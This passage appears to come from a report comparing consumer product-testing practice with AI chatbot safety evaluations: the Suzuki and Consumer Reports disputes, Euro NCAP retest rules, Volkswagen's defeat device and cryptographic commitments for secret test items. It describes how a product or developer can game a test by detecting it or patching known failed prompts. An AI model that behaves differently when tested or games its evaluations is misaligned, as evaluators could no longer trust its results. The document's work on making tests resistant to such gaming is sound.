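Suzuki sued in 1996. Consumers Union had repeated the claim several times since 1988, and the appeal concerned these later statements, according to The Auto Channel (2002), a car-news site that carried Suzuki's list of allegations. It therefore mattered what Consumers Union knew when it repeated the claim, as well as what it knew on the day of the test.

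A trial judge dismissed the case in May 2000, but an appeals panel revived it in June 2002 by two votes to one. The majority thought a jury could find that Consumers Union had "sought to produce a predetermined result" (The Auto Channel, 2003). They also saw a genuine question about whether the organisation had "purposefully avoided" information that would have undermined its assessment (The Auto Channel, 2002). The judges decided only that a jury should hear the evidence, not that anyone had rigged the test.

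Consumers Union's president, Guest (2002), replied in *Statement of Consumers Union -CU- President Jim Guest On 9th Circuit Opinion* that nothing in the ruling challenged the organisation's belief that its testing was valid and unbiased. The dissenting judge in *Suzuki Motor Corporation and American Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union*, Ferguson, objected that the majority had intruded on free expression in two of the areas where it matters most, consumer protection and public safety.

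In May 2003 the full appeals court let the ruling stand. Thirteen of its 25 judges voted against a rehearing, 11 signed a dissent and one did not take part, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Consumers Union then appealed to the Supreme Court. Its lawyer argued that the appeals judges should have weighed the evidence of actual malice independently, as Bose requires, before sending the case to a jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2003).

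Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004 without a trial. Consumers Union says it retracted nothing and paid nothing, and that Suzuki cannot refile the suit. In a joint statement, Consumers Union said it had never intended to imply that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving. Each side claimed a limited victory. Richard Samp, a lawyer whose foundation had supported Suzuki, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that companies in such cases often care more about a public statement that restores their reputation than about money.

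Isuzu brought a similar suit, which reached a jury. According to an opinion by the federal judge Boudin, Consumers Union announced its results for the 1995–1996 Isuzu Trooper at a press conference in August 1996. In April 2000 the jury found that some of the magazine's statements were false but awarded no damages.

### Changing the test while running it

A tester can have a good reason to change a test partway through. If a vehicle behaves alarmingly once, a safety organisation should find out what makes it happen again. AI evaluators routinely do the same, rewording a prompt until the chatbot gives a dangerous reply. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but it provides little evidence of how common the failure is. It also cannot fairly show that one product is worse than another if only one of them received the extra testing.

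The Suzuki case suggests keeping the search for weaknesses separate from the scored test. An evaluator could spend the first week searching, write down the final items and the reason for each change, and then run the same items on every product. If it changed the items again after seeing a score, a critic could make the same accusation Suzuki did, and outsiders couldn't judge whether it was fair because the items are secret.

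The human driver was another weakness in these tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, had said that Consumer Reports' results were unscientific and that the driver could influence them. The agency reviewed the Samurai's safety and declined to open a defect investigation.

When NHTSA later designed its own rollover tests, it used a machine to steer the vehicles. It chose two manoeuvres, the J-turn at up to 60 miles per hour and the Fishhook at up to 50, because they were objective, repeatable and able to distinguish between vehicles. In the Fishhook, the machine steers one way and then reverses when the vehicle leans furthest, so the same rule tests every vehicle at its own worst moment. Reversing after a fixed number of seconds would do this for only some vehicles, because they rock at different rates.

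A tester who improvises a long conversation with a chatbot can influence the result as much as a driver at the wheel. A fixed script removes that influence, but it may stop making sense if the chatbot asks an unexpected question. The equivalent of NHTSA's controller would be a script with rules for what the tester says next, such as disclosing the overdose as soon as the chatbot asks how the user is feeling. Another laboratory could then apply the same rules and expect similar conversations.

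### Neutral, competent and objective

In *Voraussetzungen eines zulässigen vergleichenden Warentests* (2023), a judgment on a test of bicycle carriers, the Munich regional court LG München I treated a negative product test as something that affects the manufacturer's legally protected business. German law also protects the test as free expression, so the court has to decide whether the tester met the conditions for that protection.

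Those conditions come largely from a Federal Court of Justice ruling of December 9, 1975 on ski bindings, which the German industry federation BDI describes in its advice to manufacturers. The tester must be competent and neutral, meaning independent of the companies whose products it compares. It must also be objective, which here means making a serious effort to get the right answer. A tester that meets these conditions can choose its own methods and criteria if they are defensible, and it does not lose protection merely because another expert would have chosen differently.

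The same mistake can lead to different outcomes under the two standards. The invented evaluator's scoring rule failed every reply without a telephone number, even one that sent a user who had taken an overdose to an emergency department. If the evaluator honestly believed in the rule, a developer suing in the United States would struggle to prove actual malice. A German court could ask whether any competent tester would defend the rule, and the evaluator might well lose.

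Ritter Sport, a German chocolate maker, won on a narrower point. In late 2013 Stiftung Warentest gave its whole-hazelnut chocolate the worst grade, equivalent to "poor". The foundation said the label was misleading because Ritter Sport described piperonal, a vanilla-like flavouring, as natural when it had been made chemically. It did not say the chocolate was unsafe. Ritter Sport relied on an assurance from its supplier, Symrise, that the flavouring came from plants.

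A Munich court stopped the foundation from repeating the claim, and a higher court upheld that decision in September 2014. The laboratory had found piperonal in the chocolate but had not shown how Symrise made the compound. The foundation had inferred this from what it knew about production methods and presented the inference to readers as fact. Its wide freedom to choose criteria did not help, because this was a factual claim that it could not prove.

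AI evaluators face the same temptation to report an inferred cause as a finding. The Youth AI Safety Institute observed that its new accounts produced no parental alerts, but it had to infer that the accounts' lack of history was the reason. An evaluator's report is easier to defend if it presents the missing alerts as a finding and the cause as its best explanation.

### The smoke-detector ruling

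For decades, German manufacturers rarely won more than an injunction. In its advice to companies, the industry federation BDI noted that no court had yet made a final award of damages against Stiftung Warentest. The foundation now risks such an award in a dispute over a smoke detector.

In 2020 the foundation rated a detector made by Pyrexx "poor". Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026) reports that the foundation withdrew the rating years later, after the test conditions turned out to be unsuitable and to have put the product at a disadvantage. By then Pyrexx had lost sales and much of its customers' confidence. A court ruled against the foundation in 2025, and on appeal the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held in 2026 that the foundation was liable in principle for the consequences of a faulty test.

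The appeal court limited that liability to the foundation's own misconduct and excluded errors by outside laboratories. Euro Security, a trade publication for the security industry, calls the ruling overdue but accepts that unlimited liability could have paralysed independent testing. Under this limit, it is still hard to decide who is at fault when a laboratory correctly follows an unsuitable specification. AI evaluators would face the same problem, because many rely on contractors to write prompts or on another company's model to grade replies.

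*Frankfurt Higher Regional Court*, a commentary by the law firm MTR Legal, interprets the ruling to mean that a test procedure must be sound and that others must be able to follow how the tester reached its grade, especially a very bad one. If that reading is right, an evaluator with secret test items would need to let a court or a court-appointed expert examine them in order to defend its procedure.

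### Sending manufacturers the measured values first

Stiftung Warentest has long tried to catch such mistakes before publication. Industry experts sit on the advisory boards that discuss its planned tests and can comment on the methods, the main features of the grading and how the foundation will present the results. According to BDI, the experts must keep what they learn confidential.

Once the laboratory has finished, the foundation sends each manufacturer the main values measured on its own product, without the grades, according to a guide for industry experts from BDI (2016). The manufacturer can check the figures against its own and object if they look wrong, and the foundation can then recheck them or repeat a measurement. Withholding the grades gives the manufacturer less opportunity to lobby for a better one. According to the guide, companies in the test can also ask for the finished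 article one day before it goes on sale. This gives them time to prepare a public response but not to change the result.

Advance notice works best when the company can check the reported number without the tester's materials. A smoke-detector company that learns how many seconds its alarm took to sound can test another unit from the same batch. An AI developer that learns its chatbot handled 62 of 80 overdose prompts correctly cannot check that figure without the prompts. It can run its own prompts on the same topic, though, and if the chatbot handles 79 of 80 correctly, the developer has a reason to ask how the two sets differ.

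An AI evaluator can make the notice more useful by including the test conditions, such as account ages and linking times, so that the developer can spot a wrong set-up. The bicycle-carrier manufacturers in the Munich case received the test programme before testing started. This is better still, because the tester can correct a faulty condition before spending weeks collecting results.

Even a careful notice procedure can fail to catch a flawed test. Stiftung Warentest had a well-established procedure by 2020 and still published the flawed smoke-detector rating. A manufacturer may not recognise the test's fault from the values it receives, or the tester may hear the objection and reject it.

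### Crash tests at twice the intended speed

In January 2007 Consumer Reports published crash tests of 12 infant car seats and said it could recommend only two. Several seats had come off their bases or failed in other alarming ways. The magazine wrote that it had simulated a side impact at 38 miles per hour.

NHTSA examined the data and found that the side-impact tests were far more violent than Consumer Reports had described. When NHTSA tested the same models under the conditions described, the seats stayed in their bases. Consumer Reports withdrew the article two weeks after publication. It later had outside experts review what had gone wrong and published their account, which described a misunderstanding between the magazine and the laboratory it had hired.

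The mistake came from confusing two speeds. When a moving car hits a stationary one of the same weight and the two move off together, the struck car reaches only half the speed of the car that hit it:

change in speed of the struck car = speed of the striking car / 2

A child seat in a struck car undergoes the same change in speed as the car. To imitate a side impact at 38 miles per hour, the laboratory needed to change the test seat's speed by about 19 miles per hour. It instead changed the seat's speed by about 38, which corresponds to a crash at about 76. NHTSA put the figure at more than 70. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the seats had to withstand about four times as much energy as the magazine intended.

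As in the smoke-detector test, the tester used conditions that were too unfavourable to the product. But Consumer Reports corrected its mistake in 14 days, while Stiftung Warentest took years. Consumer Reports had printed the speed it meant to test, and NHTSA, a public body with its own crash laboratory, had a reason to check it. The seats were also still in the shops, so NHTSA could test the same models.

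If a seat manufacturer had sued over the original article, the rule in Bose would probably have protected Consumer Reports, because the magazine believed its figures. Its defense would have been much weaker if it had kept repeating them after NHTSA explained the error.

### The MacBook battery test

In December 2016, Consumer Reports declined to recommend Apple's new MacBook Pro laptops because their battery life varied so much between test runs. The test loaded a series of web pages over a wireless connection until the battery ran out. Apple replied that the results did not match its own tests or its data from users. OpenAI later responded in a similar way to the Youth AI Safety Institute.

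| Model | Longest run | Shortest run | Average after Apple's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-inch with Touch Bar | 16 hours | 3.75 hours | 15.75 hours |
| 13-inch without Touch Bar | 19.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 18.75 hours |
| 15-inch | 18.5 hours | 8 hours | 17.25 hours |

Consumer Reports ran the first laptop model three times, and it lasted 16, 12.75 and 3.75 hours, an average of 10.8. Apple advertised up to 10 hours. If the magazine had published only the average, the laptop would have seemed normal and nobody would have looked for a fault.

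When Consumer Reports repeated the test in Google's Chrome browser instead of Apple's Safari, the battery lasted well every time, so the battery was probably sound. The testers gave Apple diagnostic files from the laptops, and Apple's engineers traced the problem to a setting in Safari. To imitate someone who visits new pages all day, the testers had turned off the cache, which stores pages so that the browser does not have to download them again. With the cache off, a bug sometimes made Safari reload icons over and over, which drained the battery.

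Apple said the setting was meant for web developers and did not reflect ordinary use. Consumer Reports defended using it. Both had a point, because the test condition was unusual and the fault was real. Apple fixed the fault, and Consumer Reports repeated the test on the new software. It recommended the laptops in January 2017, three weeks after its first article.

To settle the dispute, the two sides needed the results of individual runs, the diagnostic files, engineers who understood the software and a repeat under the original conditions, but they didn't have to agree on whether the original test was fair. An AI evaluator and a developer could settle a dispute over a set of crisis conversations in the same way. However, Apple had no easy way to improve the battery result without fixing the fault, while a chatbot developer could patch its responses to the failed prompts one by one. The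 evaluator would therefore need to run a parallel test as well as the repeat.

### Where an AI test is different

Pyrexx could not have altered the detectors already on shop shelves between receiving its measured values and reading the article, but an AI developer can replace a chatbot overnight. If it receives advance notice, it can fix the reported failures before publication and then truthfully say that the published rating does not describe its product. Users benefit if the fix is real, so this is no reason to withhold notice. Evaluators can rerun a random sample of the prompts the day before publication and print both results with their dates.

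People who doubted the Samurai test could still buy a used Samurai years later, but an old chatbot version may survive only in the evaluator's transcripts. Fast updates also make it riskier to repeat an old rating. Consumers Union got into trouble partly for republishing statements about a car that had not changed, but an AI evaluator that repeats last year's rating may be describing a product that no longer exists. Evaluators would remove most of the danger by putting the test date beside every mention of the rating.

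The developer also holds the logs. Consumer Reports could take diagnostic files from laptops in its own laboratory and give them to Apple, but an evaluator of a chatbot sees only the conversation, and the developer chooses which of its records to release.

A lawsuit could force the disclosure of those records. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, so an evaluator might have to hand over its records too. Suzuki built its case against Consumers Union on the organization's own records and on what the organization's staff had said at the track. A developer that sued over a secret test would ask for the prompts, the grades, the earlier drafts and staff messages about the results. A judge can limit who sees such material, for example to outside lawyers and experts, but an evaluator cannot count on keeping its test items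 from the other side altogether. It would be wise to have replacement items ready and to keep a dated record of every change to the test, since that record would be its best answer to a charge that it had decided the result in advance.

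## How car-safety programmes write their rules and handle retests

Suzuki and Consumers Union spent years arguing about a course that staff had laid out partway through a test. Car-safety programmes prevent many such arguments by writing down beforehand how they choose a car, who may object and what justifies a second test. Euro NCAP, an association of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, rates new cars in Europe with up to five stars. Its current rules are in version 8.1 of its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

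### Choosing the car and the laboratory

A Euro NCAP member, a manufacturer or a third party can nominate a model, and whoever nominates it pays for the tests. Because manufacturers sponsor tests of their own cars, the rules must prevent them from supplying a specially prepared one. The test car must be chosen at random from normal production, and a dealer must be able to sell it to the public without modification. Ideally, Euro NCAP would take cars from dealers, distribution centres or the production line. But manufacturers want the rating ready on launch day, so Euro NCAP decides how to obtain each car.

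The car must run the latest software for systems such as airbags and automatic braking. Before each test, the laboratory compares the version on the dashboard screen with the one the manufacturer has declared the latest, which Euro NCAP publishes on its website. A laboratory that tests the wrong version may have to repeat the work at its own expense.

The sponsor normally picks the laboratory, but Euro NCAP makes the final decision. A brand may not use the same laboratory more than three times in a row, presumably to prevent the two from developing too close a relationship. The limit applies to the brand, not the company, so a group with several brands can keep sending cars to one laboratory.

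If an inspector finds a prototype part in a test car, even one that has nothing to do with safety, the manufacturer faces several penalties:

- Euro NCAP requires a retest at the manufacturer's expense and withholds the rating until it has the result.
- For the manufacturer's next two models, Euro NCAP takes cars from dealers or the factory and rules out a simpler selection method based on identification numbers. It also waits until at least a month after the first customers have received theirs, so the manufacturer has no rating at launch.
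- If the manufacturer refuses to pay for the retest, Euro NCAP may pay for it and will publish the fact that it found prototype parts.

Several parts of the assessment depend on data from the manufacturer. If the data does not arrive, a car sponsored by a Euro NCAP member scores nothing for the parts that need it. If the manufacturer is the sponsor, testing cannot start without the data.

### Who may ask for a retest

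Euro NCAP can ask for a retest only if the first test did not follow the protocol or the car contained non-standard parts. It cannot order one merely because a car did surprisingly well. The retest result replaces the first result, which Euro NCAP does not publish. The laboratory pays for the retest if it made the mistake.

A manufacturer can ask for a retest when its car performs unexpectedly badly, but only under these conditions:

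1. The original test took place no later than four months after the first customers received their cars.
2. The manufacturer has found the root cause and convinced Euro NCAP that its solution is robust.
3. It will build the improvement into new cars on an agreed schedule.
4. It will also update the cars it has already made, through a recall or something equivalent that begins by the time the rating comes out.
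5. It pays for everything.

Euro NCAP first calculates a rating for the car as the manufacturer originally presented it, so a manufacturer cannot halt a test that is going badly and start again. For a retest, the manufacturer must also fix existing cars, which protects early buyers and makes a retest expensive for a company that only wants a better score. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) allows the programme to tell consumers about the recall when it publishes the result.

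A retest does not cancel penalties unrelated to the reason for the retest. Suppose an airbag opens incorrectly, and the laboratory has to repeat the crash for a reason that could not have affected the airbag. If the airbag works in the retest but the manufacturer has changed nothing, the penalty stands. This is a good rule for chatbots too, because a dangerous reply is evidence of a fault even if the same prompt gets a safe reply the next day.

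A Euro NCAP reassessment is for a car that already has a published rating and has since become safer. The rating has four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Each is worth up to 100 points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Unless the rules have changed since the first rating, a reassessment counts only if the score in any stage rises by at least 10 percent. This wording is ambiguous, because a stage score of 60 might have to reach 66 or 70, depending on whether 10 percent refers to the old score or the whole scale. If the reassessment counts, Euro NCAP publishes the new rating beside the old one.

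### Objecting to the set-up

Manufacturers may watch a laboratory prepare their car. ANCAP, the equivalent programme in Australia and New Zealand, sets out the procedure in *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025). A manufacturer that thinks something is wrong tells the assessor at the test, or writes to ANCAP's chief executive if no assessor is there. ANCAP then decides at its "sole discretion" what the laboratory should do.

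Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a manufacturer that wants the set-up changed asks the laboratory staff to do it, and Euro NCAP's secretariat settles any disagreement. Manufacturers may not alter the set-up themselves. Anyone who does is warned the first time and has to leave the second time.

Problems raised at this stage are easy to fix. In 2007, a seat manufacturer's engineer watching the Consumer Reports crash tests might have noticed that the laboratory was using twice the intended change in speed. The weakness of both procedures is that the programme running the test also rules on objections to it.

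### Spot-checking the manufacturer's own results

Modern assessments cover more conditions than a laboratory can test, so the programmes ask manufacturers to predict the results and then check some of the predictions at random. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026) describes this method for pedestrian head impacts. A grid covers the bonnet and windscreen, and the laboratory fires a dummy head at some of the grid points. Each grid point scores between 0 and 1 according to the head injury criterion, a number calculated from the head's deceleration. A value below 650 scores 1, and a value of 1,700 or more scores 0.

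The manufacturer submits a prediction for every point before testing begins. Euro NCAP then picks ten points at random, and the manufacturer can pay for up to ten more, which are also random. The results give a correction factor:

correction factor = actual score at the tested points / predicted score at the tested points

In Euro NCAP's worked example, the manufacturer's predictions add up to 154.25. The manufacturer predicted 6.25 for the ten tested points, but they scored 7.00. The correction factor is therefore 7.00 / 6.25 = 1.12, which raises the total to 172.76. If the ten points had scored only 5.00, the factor would have been 0.8 and the total 123.4.

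This formula removes most of the benefit of exaggerating. If a manufacturer inflates every prediction by 10%, the bottom of the fraction also rises by 10%, so the two cancel out. If a manufacturer exaggerates only 5% of the points, ten random tests will miss all of them about 60% of the time. But a test that hits one lowers the score for the whole grid, so the manufacturer gains little or nothing on average. Small exaggerations can still raise the score, because Euro NCAP allows a 10% tolerance on each measurement.

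The penalties are harsher for automatic braking. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speed and point of impact, and in most scenarios the laboratory tests three to five randomly chosen standard combinations. If only three of five tests match the predictions, a manufacturer that based its predictions on approved simulations keeps 60% of the score for the standard tests, while one that offered no evidence gets nothing.

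After a failed braking test, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. If p is the chance of success on each run, the chance of passing is

p + (1 − p)p²

A system that works 80% of the time therefore passes about 93% of the time. One that works half the time passes 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if one successful repeat were enough.

### How the rules change

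Euro NCAP reviews its rating criteria every three years and is supposed to keep its protocols fixed in between. Manufacturers see new rules well before they apply. The first version of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025) came out in March 2025, ten months before it took effect. Euro NCAP issued a revision that October and another in July 2026, six months into what was meant to be a fixed period.

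Publishing the rules lets outsiders find mistakes in them. ANCAP's 2025 protocol gives the score for a standard set of braking tests as the sum of the marks for each combination, divided by the points available. Taken literally, a car with 30 perfect results would score 30 points in a scenario worth one. Euro NCAP's July 2026 version multiplies the total by the points available and divides by the number of combinations, which gives the intended one point. Readers can find this kind of error in a public formula with simple arithmetic, and an AI evaluator can publish its formula without revealing any prompts.

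Carmakers write some of the test methods. If a car avoids a collision by steering instead of braking, the manufacturer explains the system to Euro NCAP and supplies a test method, which the laboratory carries out. This makes sense for a new technology that only its maker understands, but it also lets the maker choose favourable conditions. Euro NCAP's retesting protocol does not record who proposed each rule, so a reader cannot tell how much the industry influenced the protocol.

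### Volkswagen and the emissions test

The disadvantage of giving manufacturers exact test conditions is that they design for those conditions. Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that Euro NCAP's crash tests used one speed and one overlap between the car and the obstacle for 30 years. Michiel van Ratingen, the programme's secretary general, said that companies paid to deliver five stars will optimise their cars for five stars, and called this "the downside of Euro NCAP".

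Volkswagen went much further with a government emissions test. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, sought a team to test diesel cars sold in the United States. It wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could have low emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University researchers who tested the cars. The ICCT therefore had no obvious reason to want the cars to fail.

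The researchers tested three cars in a laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013. They fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW, according to Fortune (2015). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, and the other 5 to 20 times.

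The university submitted its report in May 2014. The ICCT gave the results to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator and alerted Volkswagen to a possible problem. Volkswagen disputed the findings, blaming technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. That December it announced a voluntary recall, which did not solve the problem, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*.

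On September 3, 2015, almost 16 months after the report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California regulator, CARB, that the cars contained a "defeat device". According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, this software recognised an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. EPA and CARB sent formal notices on September 18. CARB's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covers diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

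Volkswagen's objection was plausible at first, because hills, traffic and weather affect emissions and two cars are a small sample. But the regulators could test the same models again, before and after the recall, and refuse to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. An AI evaluator usually can't retest the old version of a model or withhold approval of a new one.

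Keeping the laboratory's test speeds secret might not have caught Volkswagen either, because software can recognise a car on test rollers in other ways, such as by detecting that the steering wheel never turns. The researchers found the discrepancy because they tested the cars on the road. The equivalent test for a chatbot is to make a disclosure during an ordinary conversation on a well-used account.

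### A published range instead of a fixed test

Van Ratingen's answer to gaming is to publish a range of conditions and test anywhere within it. If the range runs from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, the laboratory could test at 37. Euro NCAP began doing this for crash avoidance in 2026 and intends to extend it to crash protection.

The 2026 braking tests include small variations. The laboratory might change a pedestrian's walking speed or starting position, or let a human driver take over the steering shortly before the expected collision. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists the permitted variations in advance, but the manufacturer does not know which one the laboratory will use. If the car fails with the variation, the laboratory repeats the test without it, which shows whether the variation caused the failure.

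Euro NCAP now also uses real roads to check whether cars read speed limits correctly, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026). Van Ratingen plans to add other driver-assistance systems to these road tests in 2029.

He also said that Euro NCAP would test "whatever we think is interesting to test". That is too much discretion if the result affects the score. A programme that chooses a harder condition for one car than for another invites the accusation that Suzuki made against Consumers Union. Drawing the conditions at random from the published range avoids this, provided that outsiders can confirm the draw was random.

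### Which rules work for secret prompts

Car-safety programmes publish almost everything about a test except what they choose at random. AI evaluators must also hide the wording of their prompts, so some of the car rules need to change for AI evaluations.

| Rule for cars | Does it work with secret prompts? | What the AI evaluator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Take the product from normal production | Yes | Open ordinary accounts without telling the developer |
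| Publish the software version | Partly | Publish the test dates and ask the developer which version was running |
| Change laboratories after three tests | Partly | Rotate testers, accepting that each new group could leak the prompts |
| Withhold points when data is missing | Partly | Set a deadline for facts about how features work |
| Let the manufacturer inspect the set-up | Partly | Show the developer the settings and timing, but not the accounts or prompts |
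| Spot-check the manufacturer's results | Yes | Rerun a random sample of the developer's own tests |
| Publish every test condition | No | Publish the range of topics and situations |

The last rule fails for AI evaluations because braking and conversation are different kinds of task. ANCAP's grid for a pedestrian crossing from the near side has six speeds, five points of impact, and day and night versions, or 60 combinations. Preparing for all 60 means building a car that brakes for pedestrians, but a developer that prepares for all 1,000 prompts in a crisis test may only have taught its model to answer those prompts.

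An evaluator can still publish a range, which might cover the topics, how urgent each situation is, whether the user states the danger openly or hints at it, and how long the conversation lasts before the disclosure. But the limits of this range are less clear than those of a range of speeds, because a developer could reasonably dispute whether a sarcastic remark about pills hints at an overdose. The evaluator needs written definitions with examples, and someone would still need to review disputes about particular prompts.

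With a deadline for developers to submit data, the Youth AI Safety Institute could have learned about the linking delay in ChatGPT's parental alerts before running its tests. Giving a product zero because its developer answered late would mislead parents if the feature worked. It would be fairer to make the developer pay for any retest its late answer made necessary.

Spot checks could settle another part of the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens: OpenAI's claim that its own larger dataset showed better results. Real users' conversations are private, but a developer could run 5,000 prompts of its own and give the evaluator the prompts, replies and grades. Suppose the developer reports that 97% of the replies were good. The evaluator picks 200 of the prompts at random, sends them from ordinary accounts and finds 180 good replies, while the developer had counted 194 for the same prompts. The correction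 factor is 180 / 194, or about 0.93, which lowers the overall score from 97% to 90%.

This check exposes none of the evaluator's secret prompts. It can catch lenient grading, or a product that behaves better in the developer's tests than on a user's account, but it cannot show that the developer chose easy prompts, because the evaluator samples from the same collection. Euro NCAP avoids that problem by defining the grid itself. To do the same, an AI evaluator would at least have to prescribe the mix of topics and difficulty.

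### Retesting a chatbot after a patch

Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot, which fell 20 short of the 950 correct replies it needed, has fixed a fault and wants a retest. The cheapest method would be to send the 70 failed prompts again and add any new passes to the old 930. This can pass a chatbot that has not improved at all. In the earlier example, all 70 failures came from a group of 100 prompts that the chatbot handled correctly 30% of the time, so about 21 of them would pass on another attempt:

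930 + 70 × 0.3 = 951

Euro NCAP's requirement of two successful repeats would reduce the expected score to 930 + 70 × 0.3², or about 936. That removes most of the luck, but it does not show whether the developer fixed the underlying fault or only wrote better answers to the failed prompts. The evaluator needs new prompts for that. A retest modelled on Euro NCAP's rules could go like this:

1. The developer explains the root cause in writing. For example, a filter may have replaced the chatbot's advice with a general refusal whenever a user named a medicine and a dose.
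2. The developer releases the fix to every user, and the evaluator uses retired prompts to confirm that it has reached ordinary accounts.
3. The evaluator runs a parallel test of 1,000 fresh prompts on all the original topics and reruns the original 1,000 in the same week.
4. The score on the fresh prompts decides the new rating, and the evaluator publishes it with the old one and both dates.

The original prompts are useful for comparison:

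| What the developer did | Score on the original prompts | Score on the fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the fault | 970 | 966 |
| Patched the known failures | 990 | 934 |
| Changed nothing that matters | 931 | 928 |

With scores like those in the middle row, chance would produce a gap of more than about 17 prompts only one time in 20. If the two sets are equally difficult, a gap of 56 strongly suggests that the developer patched individual prompts.

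The retest has to cover every topic because a patch can improve responses on one and worsen them on another. For example, a retest of ChatGPT for Teens limited to substance use would have missed the fall in hotline referrals on depression.

Euro NCAP's 10% threshold does not work here, since a chatbot that scores 93% cannot improve by 10%. The evaluator could instead require the developer to halve the number of failures. Reducing failures from 70 to 35 would raise the score to 965 and put the whole 95% confidence interval above the pass mark.

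Retests also need a limit. A chatbot that has not improved can eventually pass by luck, and every attempt reveals another 1,000 prompts to the developer's computers. Requiring the developer to identify a root cause and pay for new prompts would discourage speculative requests. The evaluator could also allow only one retest per rating.

Euro NCAP can reasonably leave out the original result after a retest, because the manufacturer has to fix the cars it has already made. A chatbot update reaches existing users even faster, but the developer can reverse it just as fast. Euro NCAP asks manufacturers every year to confirm that a rated car's software and hardware have not changed, or that any changes would still meet its criteria, and it can suspend the rating if they don't answer. A chatbot would need this check every month, along with a few new prompts that test for the fault the developer said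 it had fixed.

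## Fixing the test in advance with cryptographic commitments and random draws

A carmaker can read Euro NCAP's rules before a test and find out afterwards which points on the bonnet the laboratory hit. A chatbot developer can't check a secret test this way. If the developer suspects that the evaluator dropped prompts the chatbot handled well, or moved the pass mark after seeing the score, the evaluator can do little but deny it. Two tools from cryptography provide better evidence. The evaluator can publish a commitment, which is a short code that fixes the contents of a hidden file, and it can use a public source of random numbers to choose the test items.

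### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. To commit to a test item, the evaluator takes these steps:

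1. It generates a long random value, called a salt, for that item.
2. It joins the salt to the item and hashes them together: commitment = SHA-256(salt + item).
3. It publishes the commitment with the date and keeps the salt and the item secret.
4. To open the commitment later, it reveals both. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published code.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a cryptographic commitment is binding if nobody can open it to a different item, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the item.

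Without the salt, anyone could work out a committed value that is easy to guess. If a pass mark is a whole percentage, for example, they could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9901*, an internet standard for digital credentials, requires a fresh salt for every hidden value and recommends at least 128 random bits. That allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different salts, far too many to try.

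Even prompts too long to guess, such as a 60-word message about an overdose, need a salt, because the developer already has them in its logs. Without a salt, it could hash every logged message, compare the results with the published codes and pick out all 1,000 test prompts. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reports software that salted and hashed 100,000 items on a laptop in a fifth of a second. At that speed, a search through 100 million messages would take just over three minutes.

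### Opening one item without the others

If the evaluator hashed its whole item bank as one file, it could prove that a single item belonged to the bank only by revealing everything. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. With four items, the evaluator commits to each one separately to get codes a, b, c and d. It then hashes the codes in pairs and hashes the two results together:

root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

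It publishes only the root. To open the third item, it reveals the item, its salt, the code d and the combined code H(a, b). A critic can compute c from the item and its salt, then H(c, d), then the root, without learning any other item. Each item needs its own salt here too, because opening one item reveals its neighbour's code.

The number of extra codes grows slowly with the number of items. *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data marketplaces, defines it as the base-2 logarithm of the number of items, rounded up, which gives 10 codes for a bank of 1,000 items and 15 for a bank of 20,000. For a test of this size, a plain list of commitments works just as well. Karamuk and colleagues' lists take up 67 bytes an item, so a list for 1,000 items is only 67 kilobytes. A tree is more useful for very large banks, or when the evaluator wants one code short enough to print in a report.

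### What to fix besides the questions

An evaluator that fixes only its prompts in advance can still change the result by changing how it marks the answers. It therefore needs to fix several other things too, some of which do not exist until the test is under way.

| Material | When to fix it | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Before the test | Replacing prompts after seeing the replies |
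| Scoring rules and pass mark | Before the test | Moving the standard to get a particular verdict |
| Analysis plan, including retries and exclusions | Before the test | Dropping inconvenient results |
| Transcripts | Before grading | Editing replies |
| Grades | Before anyone calculates the score | Regrading to save or sink a product |

The evaluator doesn't need a commitment for anything it can publish with a date, which usually includes the scoring rules and pass mark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for evaluators to register in advance the kinds of harm they will look for, the failure rates the test can detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, asks evaluators to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say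 whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

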